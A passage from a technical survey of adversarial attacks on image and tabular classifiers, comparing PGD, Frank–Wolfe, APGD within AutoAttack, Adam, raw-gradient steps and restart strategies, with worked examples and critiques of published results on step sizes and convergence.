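The required sizes are also far from those used in practice. If all the constants were 1, the guarantee for CIFAR-10 images would require about 520 million hidden units and an ℓ2 budget of at most 0.0025. Changing one pixel value by a single 8-bit step already exceeds that budget, with an ℓ2 length of 0.0039. Deng and colleagues expect slower convergence later in training, when the error and hence the gradient are smaller. In their 2020 experiments on MNIST, many epochs of adversarial training made it much harder for PGD to escape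 points where the attack loss was lowest.

### The Frank–Wolfe attack

The Frank–Wolfe attack avoids projection onto the budget by always moving towards a point inside it. Chen and colleagues adapted it from a 1956 optimisation method. At each iteration the attack finds the point vₜ in the budget that would have the highest loss if J were linear, and moves a fraction γ of the way there:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)xₜ + γvₜ.

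Under an ℓ∞ constraint, vₜ is the corner x₀ + ε · sign(gₜ), where x₀ is the unmodified input. A pixel already at its corner value doesn't move, while one at the opposite limit moves by 2γε. With γ = 1, the first iteration is the same as FGSM.

The gain that the linear approximation predicts for going all the way to vₜ is the Frank–Wolfe gap:

c(xₜ) = max (x − xₜ) · gₜ, over all x in the budget.

The gap is never negative, because x = xₜ gives zero, and it is zero exactly at a stationary point. If D is the largest ℓ2 distance between two points in the budget, smoothness gives

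J(xₜ₊₁) ≥ J(xₜ) + γc(xₜ) − Lγ²D²/2.

Summing over T steps and choosing the best fixed γ gives min c(xₜ) ≤ D√(2LR/T), a rate of O(1/√T). For an ℓ∞ budget, D = 2ε√d, so the bound is 2ε times the best bound for sign steps. Unlike the sign-step bound, the Frank–Wolfe bound still holds when pixels reach the edge of the budget.

Chen and colleagues prove the same rate for a version with momentum, which replaces gₜ with a running average of gradients. Their bound has an extra factor of √((3 − β)/(1 − β)), where β is the weight on past gradients. At β = 0.9 this factor is about 4.6, so momentum weakens the guarantee even though Chen and colleagues use it to speed up the attack.

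In 2018 tests, Frank–Wolfe, PGD and a momentum version of the sign attack all reached 100% success in targeted attacks on undefended networks. On ImageNet images, Frank–Wolfe needed 4.8 iterations on average and PGD needed 8.7. Frank–Wolfe was therefore faster on these easy targets, but the results don't show that it searches better on images where PGD fails.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) compares PGD with several Frank–Wolfe variants. The accuracies it reports for both methods are for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The best first-order step under ℓ1 puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest derivative. On a ResNet-56 that classified 94.37% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, ten steps at a budget of 64/255 lowered accuracy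 to 92.08% with Frank–Wolfe and 94.19% with PGD. Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three pixel values on average, while PGD changed nearly 3,000.

Frank–Wolfe beat PGD under ℓ1, but probably because PGD moved in a poor direction for that norm, spreading a tiny budget over almost every pixel. The comparison doesn't show which method is better under ℓ∞, where both follow the sign of the gradient. The more elaborate variants didn't clearly improve on plain Frank–Wolfe.

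Two other results in the comparison need caution. Frank–Wolfe's apparent speed advantage over PGD on the ResNet, about 100 times, must come mostly from the implementation, because one Frank–Wolfe step also appears over 100 times faster than FGSM, though each needs just one gradient. The ten-step Frank–Wolfe accuracies for a vision transformer are almost certainly a copying error, because they match the ResNet's at all four budgets, while five steps left the transformer's accuracy almost unchanged.

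### Measuring how far a run is from stationary

The Frank–Wolfe gap is easy to compute at the end of any attack, including PGD. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed it for this purpose under the name first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. To derive its ℓ∞ form, write g for the gradient at the attacked image xₖ and split x − xₖ into (x − x₀) − (xₖ − x₀). Only the first part depends on x, and its largest product with g is ε‖g‖₁, the gain of a full sign step. Hence

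c(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x₀) · g.

Each pixel's contribution to the measure is its absolute derivative times its distance from the limit towards which the derivative points. The measure is zero when every pixel is either at that limit or has a derivative of zero.

For two pixels with ε = 8/255, a perturbation of (8/255, 2/255) and a gradient of (3, −1), the first term is 4 × 8/255 = 32/255. The dot product is 24/255 − 2/255 = 22/255, so the measure is 10/255, or about 0.039. All of it comes from the second pixel, which is 10/255 above its best position at −8/255. If the attack moves the pixel there and the gradient stays the same, the measure falls to zero. If the gradient's second component changes to +1 on the way, the measure rises to 16/255, because the pixel is now at the wrong end of its range.

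The formula omits the constraint that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel can't become darker, so a negative derivative there should add nothing. The evaluator can correct this by measuring each pixel's distance to the limit it can actually reach.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC in 2019 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They sorted images attacked with ten-step PGD into 20 groups by FOSC, and the groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used FOSC to find misleading PGD results. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on original and attacked images. On CIFAR-100, one TRADES network had 28.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Another run that differed only in its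 random seed had 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. FOSC rose sharply in the misleading run while PGD accuracy hardly changed.

Li and colleagues explain the link by considering a single pixel. If every step had moved the pixel in the same direction and the steps were long enough in total, the pixel would have reached its limit and FOSC would be zero. A positive value therefore means that the gradient changed sign during the attack.

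A low FOSC is weaker evidence than a high one. FOSC is proportional to the gradient, so it is zero when an overconfident model's cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, although the attack hasn't moved. Even when a zero is correct, smoothness only guarantees that the loss at the stationary point is within 2L∞ε² of the highest loss in the budget, because two points in an ℓ∞ budget can be 2ε apart. The corresponding bound for FGSM is L∞ε², because FGSM starts from the centre of the budget.

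### A loss with a guarantee for the attack

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) changed the loss to obtain a guarantee that doesn't require random weights or a wide network. Their network outputs a single score f(x) for two classes, labeled y = ±1, so the product z = y · f(x) is positive when the model classifies x correctly. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the attack uses its reflection, −log(1 + eᶻ), instead.

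Both losses rise as z falls, so they have the same maximisers and the same gradient direction, but their gradients differ in size. At z = 5, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of the score by 0.007, and the reflected loss multiplies it by 0.993. Raw gradient steps on the reflected loss therefore stay large while the model is right and become small only after an error. The reflected loss is also concave in z, which is necessary for the proof.

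A 2023 experiment tested this on a small network with ordinary training that separated handwritten zeros from ones. The network's error rate under ℓ2 PGD was 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Under FGSM it was 23.6% with both losses, as expected, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and ignores its size.

The theorem covers one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope λ instead of setting them to zero. With m hidden units, take output weights of ±1/√m, and let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared hidden weights. Suppose that some allowed input x* fools the model by a margin, so that z is at most −β‖W‖ there, with β ≥ 2ε(1 − λ). After T steps of size η ≤ 1/‖W‖², the best input that PGD has found satisfies

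p* ≤ 2p + 4ε²/(ηT),

where p* and p are the probabilities of the wrong class at x* and at PGD's input. In a long run, p is at least about half of p*. That alone doesn't guarantee an error, since half of p* is never more than 50%. An earlier inequality in the proof does guarantee one in a long enough run if p* is above about 85%.

The margin condition is very restrictive. A change of length ε can alter the score by at most ε‖W‖, so if the model classifies the unmodified image correctly, β must be less than ε. Combined with β ≥ 2ε(1 − λ), this requires λ to be greater than 1/2. The proof also assumes that any two points in the budget are at most ε apart, but they can be 2ε apart. Correcting this raises the requirement to λ greater than 3/4. An ordinary ReLU has λ = 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks on images that a ReLU network classifies correctly.

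Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that they can't remove the margin except for linear models. PGD only gets close to the best attack in finite time, so an adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary could take arbitrarily long to find.

### What ReLU kinks change

The 1/T bound, the sign-step bound and the Frank–Wolfe rate all need a finite L, which a ReLU network lacks because its gradient jumps. Chen and colleagues concede this but argue that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations, makes the loss much smoother. Batch normalisation may make the jumps smaller, but it doesn't remove them.

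A modified bound shows the effect of small jumps. Suppose that over a distance r the gradient changes by at most Lr + b, where b allows for the jumps. The guaranteed gain of a sign step becomes

α‖gₜ‖₁ − Lα²d/2 − bα√d.

Shrinking α makes the second term negligible compared with the first, but it does not do the same for the third, because the first and third terms are both proportional to α. The guarantee therefore no longer applies once ‖gₜ‖₁ falls to b√d, however small the steps are. If b is small, the smooth theory approximately holds until the gradient becomes small.

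Near a peak formed by a kink, the gradient doesn't become small. The loss −|x| has its maximum at zero, but its derivative is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, however close the attack gets. Generalised gradients handle this case by including every weighted average of the gradients on the surrounding linear pieces. At the peak, these averages cover every value from −1 to 1, including zero, so the peak counts as stationary.

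*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition to prove convergence for ReLU networks without assuming smoothness. The theorem covers a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that has no fixed budget and minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the label remains correct. The step sizes must tend to zero and have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. Step sizes proportional to 1/k at iteration k meet these conditions, but those proportional to 1/√k don't. If the iterates keep returning arbitrarily close to a point strictly inside the pixel range, that point is then stationary in the generalised sense. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate.

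Kinks also affect the stationarity measure, which uses the gradient from only one side. Just to the right of the peak of −|x|, the derivative is −1 and FOSC is slightly more than ε, although the attack has almost reached the maximum. A high FOSC on a ReLU network can therefore come from an unfinished attack or from a point beside a sharp ridge. Continuing the run with smaller steps helps distinguish the two cases, because an unfinished attack should still be able to raise the loss substantially.

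## Choosing and changing the step size

An attack's steps must be long enough to move each pixel to its most damaging value in the iterations available, but long steps overshoot when the pixel is near that value. Most strong attacks therefore start with long steps and shorten them as they run.

### Steps too short to cover the budget

In T sign steps of size α, a pixel can move by at most Tα. A pixel that starts at its original value is ε away from each of its limits, so it can reach either one only if Tα ≥ ε. After a random start, the pixel may be at one limit when the gradient points towards the other, and crossing to the other limit requires Tα ≥ 2ε. If the step size changes during the run, the sum of the step sizes replaces Tα. The same conditions apply to an ℓ2 attack with normalised gradients, because the ℓ2 budget is a ball of radius ε.

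With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel needs at least four steps to reach a limit of its allowed range from the centre, and at least eight from the opposite limit. If the gradient reverses, the pixel may have to cross back over the range, which takes another 2ε of movement. Durgule used the common setting of 20 steps of ε/4, which total 5ε. That is enough for a pixel to move from the centre to one limit and then cross the whole range twice.

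Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, encountered the reach problem on classifiers that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. Their neural networks take numerical features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They attacked at ten budgets from 0 to 0.30 and averaged the accuracy over that range. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step FGSM on both datasets. It left an average accuracy of 72.5% on the phishing data, compared with 61.0% for FGSM, and 73.3% on the intrusion data, compared with 69.2%.

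Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Such a run, started at the unmodified input, produces the same inputs at a budget of 0.30 as at 0.10, because no feature moves far enough for the projection to change it. FGSM, by contrast, moves every feature by the full ε at every budget.

Rajhans and Khawarev then varied the step size and kept the number of steps at ten. The table gives their results on the intrusion data, where FGSM left an average accuracy of 71.3% in this second test.

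| Step size | Sum of ten steps | Average accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4 |

Ten steps can cover a budget of 0.30 only if each is at least 0.03. This explains well why PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05.

Rajhans and Khawarev explain it differently, arguing that clipping after each step keeps PGD from reaching the boundary at small budgets. But clipping puts an overshooting feature exactly on the boundary. They also say that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, but those steps add up to only 0.10. They call the problem specific to normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for any input, and Pan's three-step attack on images fell short of its budget in the same way.

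As a remedy, they suggest setting α = ε/T at each budget. This just satisfies the condition for a start at the centre. A pixel reaches its limit only if its derivative keeps the same sign at every step. With ten steps, a single step in the wrong direction leaves it 20% of ε short. If the attack starts at a random point, only about half the pixels are close enough to reach the limit that the gradient points towards.

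A decreasing schedule can have the same weakness. *PGD-Imp* (2024), which aims for perturbations that people can't see, scales its schedule so that the steps add up to exactly ε. If 100 steps shrink linearly under this rule, the first 30 use up half the total. A pixel that has moved back and forth during those steps and ended near its original value can cover only half the distance to its limit in the remaining 70.

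### Steps too long to settle

For many pixels, the most damaging value is at one of the limits of the perturbation budget, and overshooting it is harmless because the projection brings the pixel back. Overshooting is a problem for pixels whose most damaging value lies inside the budget.

For a single pixel x, the loss −(x − 0.3)² peaks at x = 0.3. Sign steps of 0.25 starting from x = 0 move the pixel to 0.25, then past the peak to 0.5, and then back and forth between those two values.

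If we halve the step to 0.125 and restart from the better point, 0.25, the pixel moves to 0.375, which is worse, and then back to 0.25. If we halve the step again, to 0.0625, the pixel moves from 0.25 to 0.3125, which is 0.0125 from the peak, compared with 0.05 before. A halving may not help immediately, but it does reduce the worst-case error. Once a run with step α straddles the peak, the better of its two points is within α/2 of the peak, and the loss there is at most (α/2)² below its maximum. Each halving divides that limit by four.

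The attack also has to keep the best point it has visited. A run that stopped at 0.5 and returned its last input would report a loss of −0.04, although it had reached −0.0025 earlier. An evaluator should save any misclassified input as soon as it appears, because the model may correctly classify a later input with a higher cross-entropy.

In this example, successive derivatives have opposite signs, so their cosine is −1. Durgule likewise interprets negative cosines between successive gradients as oscillation. In a real attack, some pixels may oscillate while others move steadily, so the overall cosine can stay positive.

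A flat loss curve doesn't prove that an attack has finished, because the loss also levels off when a run starts to oscillate. Durgule's loss curves levelled off before the twentieth step, and Durgule concluded that 20 steps were enough. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually stopped improving after a few iterations, at a lower level than an attack with shrinking steps reached. It kept improving for longer only with extremely small steps, and the final results were no better. This agrees with the sign-step bound, in which more iterations can't remove the error due to a fixed step.

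Readers can learn little about an attack's strength from the number of iterations unless the evaluator also reports the step size. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that fixed sign steps of around ε/10 had been suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

The simplest remedy is a schedule chosen in advance. Antoniou and colleagues describe one that decreases along a cosine curve from 2ε to 0. Over 100 steps, its step sizes add up to about 100ε, so the attack can move far enough, and the last ten steps are each smaller than ε/20. A preset schedule shrinks the steps at the same rate whether the loss is still rising quickly or stopped rising long ago.

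### How APGD adjusts its steps

APGD (Auto-PGD) shrinks the step based on how the loss is progressing. Croce and Hein designed it so that the evaluator has to choose only the number of iterations.

The first step has size η = 2ε, which is long enough to take a pixel from one limit to the other. If the run starts at the unmodified input, this first step lands on the FGSM image, because the projection cuts the move back to ε. After that, each iteration combines a new step with part of the previous move:

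z = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇J(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).

The second line adds momentum, which reduces the swings that such long steps cause. Suppose a pixel has just moved from −ε to ε, measured from its original value, and its derivative then changes sign. Without momentum it would move back to −ε, but with momentum it moves by only 0.75 × (−2ε) + 0.25 × 2ε = −ε and returns to its original value.

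At a few fixed checkpoints, APGD halves η if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
2. η was not halved at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The one-pixel oscillation between 0.25 and 0.5 meets the first condition because only half of its steps increase the loss. The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If a run repeats four small rises in the loss and then one large fall, 80% of its steps increase the loss, but it never improves on its best point.

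Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the input with the highest loss so far. With shorter steps, the attack searches a smaller region, so it makes sense to centre that region on the best point found.

The checkpoints come closer together as the run goes on. The first is at 22% of the iterations. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before it, but never shorter than six. The gaps are therefore 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 per cent, which for 100 iterations gives checkpoints at

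22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

If a halving condition holds at every checkpoint, the step is ε after iteration 22, ε/2 after 41 and ε/4 after 57, and it continues down to ε/64 after 93. In the published algorithm, the checkpoint at 99 comes after the last update, so halving the step there has no effect on the search. Even under this fastest possible decay, the steps after iteration 70 add up to 1.97ε (ignoring momentum). A pixel on the wrong side of its allowed range can therefore still cross almost all of that range in the last 30 iterations.

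The checkpoints are percentages of the planned number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size until iteration 220. Stopping it after 100 iterations would not give the same result as a run planned for 100. Croce and Hein found in their tests that longer runs increased the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss. They attribute this to the longer phase of large steps.

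### APGD within AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
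- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

APGD needs one gradient per iteration, so running both versions takes about 1,000 gradients for an image on which neither succeeds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the same halving rule and ensemble.

The targeted version of APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks in 2020, coming within 12 percentage points of the best attack on all 49 deterministic models. APGD on cross-entropy uses the same rule for step sizes, so its much larger failures come from the loss and the lack of targeting.

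No step-size rule helps if the gradients are useless. Xiao and colleagues proposed a network whose output is discontinuous in its input. Its robust accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 32.34% with the targeted loss. FAB fooled it on no additional images, but Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

### APGD against fixed steps

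Croce and Hein tested APGD against PGD on the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. On each model, they compared APGD with whichever of the six PGD versions did best. This is a demanding test, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which version that will be.

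APGD beat or tied with the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The best single fixed step was ε/4 with momentum. Average robust accuracy was lower under APGD than under that version by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR.

Differences on individual models can be much larger. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of five CIFAR-10 models under PGD without momentum and under APGD, all with cross-entropy loss. The last column gives robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack.

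| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 | 44.04 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 | 41.47 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (ε = 0.02) | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 | 3.53 | 1.02 |
| Feature Scatter | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 | 36.64 |
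| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 | 69.36 | 36.45 |

No fixed step size works well on all five models. A step of 2ε is the worst choice on the first three and the best on the last two, where it beats even APGD.

With cross-entropy, APGD lost on 11 models. On five, the margin was less than 0.1 points. On the other six, which include Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, it lost by 2.2 to 6.8 points to PGD with a step of 2ε and no momentum. A sign step of that size moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative to one of its limits, so the attack moves between corners of the allowed region and never tests points inside it. Croce and Hein describe it as an "informed random search" and suspect that these defences have made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, which is a form of gradient masking.

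If a step size of 2ε beats smaller steps by several points, an evaluator should therefore distrust the gradients rather than simply adopt the larger step. On those six models, robust accuracy was still 17 to 34 points lower under AutoAttack than under the best PGD attack.

The comparison controls for momentum and is good evidence that APGD is better than a fixed step. It doesn't show that the adaptive rule is better than a schedule fixed in advance, because none of the six versions used shrinking steps. Returning to the best point may also account for part of the gain. Antoniou and colleagues mention a later attack, ACG, which builds each direction from earlier gradients by the conjugate-gradient method and outperforms APGD on many robust models.

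### Sign steps and raw gradients

APGD changes its step size, but each sign step still uses the same size for every pixel. A raw-gradient step moves pixel i by α|gᵢ|, so it shrinks as the derivative approaches zero. This would stop the one-pixel example from oscillating if α were small enough. However, pixels with small derivatives hardly move.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* compared sign steps with raw gradients in 2023 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After seven steps, 86.9% of pixel values were at a limit with sign steps and 59.1% with raw gradients. Raw gradients gave the stronger attack after one step, reducing robust accuracy to 58.74%, compared with 65.51% for sign steps. By the seventh step, sign steps were stronger, with a robust accuracy of 43.19% compared with 44.54% for raw gradients.

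The paper attributes the sign's advantage to its larger moves and supports this with a theorem for a small ReLU network. The theorem shows only that the upper limit on how much a step can raise the loss grows with the size of the move, so it doesn't prove that a larger move raises the loss more.

Clipping also causes a problem for raw gradients. Suppose successive gradients would move a pixel by 3ε and then by −0.5ε. Ordinary PGD clips the first move to ε and discards the rest, so the second move brings the pixel back to 0.5ε. The paper's alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), stores the unclipped total and clips a copy of it whenever it needs a gradient, and again at the end. In this example, the stored value goes from 3ε to 2.5ε, and the pixel stays at its limit. As the total grows, each new gradient becomes a smaller part of it, so brief reversals have less effect.

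RGD lowered this network's robust accuracy to 42.88% with only 70.6% of pixel values at a limit, so reaching the limits is not enough to explain a strong attack.

The white-box gains from RGD are small. Across 19 combinations of model and budget, seven RGD steps lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 points more than seven sign steps did, with the step size tuned for both methods. The gap was smaller at 20 steps. Replacing the first two of APGD's 100 steps with RGD steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points across 11 models.

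RGD improved transfer to other networks much more, which matters to an attacker who can't read the target's weights. The 2023 tests used adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255 on ImageNet. RGD raised the success rate on three other ordinary networks by 4.9 to 8.3 percentage points. On the ResNet-50 itself, it succeeded slightly less often than sign steps (99.30% compared with 99.97%), so better transfer doesn't imply a stronger white-box attack.

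### Adam

Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, gives each pixel its own step size. It divides a running average of the pixel's derivatives by the square root of a running average of their squares. If the derivative stays the same, the ratio is close to 1 and the pixel moves by about α, as it would with a sign step. If the derivative keeps its size but changes sign at every step, the derivatives nearly cancel in the first average. With Adam's usual weight of 0.9 on past gradients, the pixel then moves by only about α/19. The step also shrinks if the derivative becomes smaller than it was earlier in the run.

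Gowal and colleagues found in 2019 that Adam gave more consistent results than sign steps and was less sensitive to the choice of α. They usually started with α = 0.1 and divided it by ten halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. At ε = 8/255, the initial α is more than three times the budget, so a pixel with a steady derivative goes straight to its limit. The final α of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step.

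These white-box findings have exceptions. Sign steps worked better on some models, such as those with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs. Gowal and colleagues present their settings as a starting point that evaluators must tune for each model.

### Random steps for each pixel

Random step sizes can break a cycle without shrinking the average step. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for every pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a. The average step stays at a throughout the run, so the attack never settles, but a pixel is very unlikely to alternate between the same two values.

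They tested this in 2019 on networks from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with 20 iterations, random steps lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92%, but with 100 iterations they lowered it only from 45.29% to 45.20%. They write that the advantage on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of steps, but in these figures it shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.09. On MNIST the gain persisted, at 0.84 points after 100 iterations and 0.91 after 500.

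The CIFAR-10 figures compare random steps with PGD at its original settings. Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step also made PGD stronger, so part of the gain from random steps at 20 iterations may come from a poorly chosen fixed step. They tested only white-box attacks, not transfer.

### Scaling by accumulated gradients

A sign step divides each derivative by its absolute value. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, published in December 2025, uses AdaGrad, which divides the derivative by the root-mean-square of all that pixel's derivatives so far and multiplies the result by 1/√t at iteration t. A pixel with a constant derivative therefore moves by α, then 0.71α, then 0.58α, and by 0.32α at the tenth step. The step is even shorter if the derivative has become small compared with its past values.

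This decay again raises the concern that the steps may not move a pixel far enough. The paper's experiments use ten iterations with α = ε/10, which move a pixel with a constant derivative by only 0.50ε in total. If the derivative grows during the attack, as it often does with cross-entropy on a confidently classified image, the pixel can move further, but never by more than ε in total.

The main experiments can't show much about white-box strength because they attack an undefended ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255, where PGD succeeded on 98.7% of images, APGD on 99.6% and AdaGrad on 99.8%. The paper's main method, AdaMI, applies similar scaling to a running sum of gradients. Both AdaMI and the sign-based attack with the same momentum succeeded on every image. On seven other networks, AdaMI transferred better than that sign-based attack by 0.4 to 4.3 points.

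Accumulated-gradient scaling did raise white-box success rates when one perturbation had to fool three networks at once, which is harder than fooling one. AdaGrad raised the rates by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points compared with sign steps without momentum, and AdaMI raised them by 0.7 to 3.1 points compared with sign steps with momentum. All three networks had ordinary training, so it remains unclear whether this scaling would lower an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy below what APGD finds.

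## Using several starting points

Each run of an attack ends at one point, and a better step-size rule only improves the search along the path to it. Evaluators therefore often repeat the attack from other starting points within the budget, called restarts, and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. A restart can take as much computation as the original run, so it is only worthwhile if it is likely to end at a usefully different point.

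### What 100,000 restarts found

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and continued each run until the cross-entropy loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so they were separate maxima.

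They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. If they were right, an evaluator would gain little from restarts.

An evaluator counts errors, and runs that end with similar losses can include both successes and failures. Suppose the runs on one image end with margins z_m − z_y that are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 2% of the runs then end above zero and fool the model. With cross-entropy, two end points can have the same loss when only one of them fools the model.

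A handful of images is also too few to detect a problem that affects one image in 200. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 180 runs of tuned PGD, each 1,000 steps long, and measured a robust accuracy of 44.51%. When they targeted the wrong classes one at a time, using the same number of gradients, they measured 44.05%. So for at least 46 of the 10,000 test images, the targeted attack found an adversarial example that the 180 runs had missed. The conjecture was nearly right for this network, but it is badly wrong for some others.

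### The probability that a restart succeeds

If one run fools the model on a given image with probability p, then n independent runs succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent restart succeeds with probability p = 0.02, at least one of 50 restarts succeeds about 64% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes 149 restarts. If p = 0, adding restarts doesn't help.

Runs from independently drawn starting points are independent for a single image, but their results are correlated across a test set. If one run fails on an image, the next is more likely than average to fail on it too, which makes restarts less useful. For example, if a single run has a 2% chance of fooling the model on every image, 50 restarts succeed on about 64% of images. If the chance is instead 4% on half the images and zero on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 50 restarts succeed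 on only 43.5% of all images. If a run always succeeds on 2% of images and never on the rest, 50 restarts succeed on the same 2% as a single run.

Extra starting points can add little to an attack's success rate. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) compared one 100-step run of APGD with five such runs, using the margin loss on 64 robust models. The four extra runs raised the success rate by less than 0.4 percentage points on 63 of the models and by 0.94 points on the other, an MMA model.

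### Starting points with different outputs

Random pixel noise barely changes a network's outputs because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel, as they do in a linear classifier. Runs that start from random noise therefore begin with almost the same logits and usually the same highest-scoring wrong class. If the gradient also changes slowly, as it does in many adversarially trained networks, the runs keep moving towards that class. Their end points can still differ in many pixels that hardly affect the outputs, which may be why Mądry and colleagues found distant maxima with similar losses.

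Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starting points by their effect on the logits. Each restart works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the input, of the weighted sum of the logits.
3. Take a sign step along this gradient and project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once with the same weights, then run the ordinary attack from the resulting point.

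For example, if the weights are 0.9 for "truck" and −0.7 for "dog", the starting point tends to have a higher truck logit and a lower dog logit than the original image. The next restart draws new weights, so it moves the outputs in a different direction.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with random pixel starts. Taking the same number of ordinary PGD steps from random pixel starts raised the distance only to 0.43, so the diversity comes from the random weights, not just from moving further.

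They then compared the two kinds of start with equal computation, using 20 restarts of 20 steps each and counting the two initial steps among the 20. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, output-diversified starts lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45%. The reduction was 1.2 points on an ImageNet network and only 0.1 points on an MNIST network.

### Targeting each wrong class in turn

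Output-diversified starts favour a particular wrong class only by chance. Gowal and colleagues instead choose a target class t, maximise z_t − z_y, and change t at each restart. In their one-dimensional example, half of the random starts lead towards a class that can't overtake the true one, so two random restarts have a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance of success. Targeting each of the two wrong classes once always succeeds in this example.

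They prove that this strategy is optimal if the logits are linear throughout the budget. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear too, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The largest possible margin is the largest of these maxima, so one run per wrong class is enough to find the worst case. Ordinary PGD on the margin loss has no such guarantee even on a linear model, because the wrong class with the highest logit can change from one point to another. In a simulation with a million random linear classifiers of three classes, two random restarts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. Where only one wrong class could overtake the true one, the figure fell to 92.39%.

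Adversarially trained deep networks are nonlinear, but they are often close to linear near an image. The table compares attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. It lists the maximum number of gradients per image, since an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradients | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random pixel starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06 |
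| PGD, output-diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45 |
| Tuned PGD, random pixel starts | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51 |
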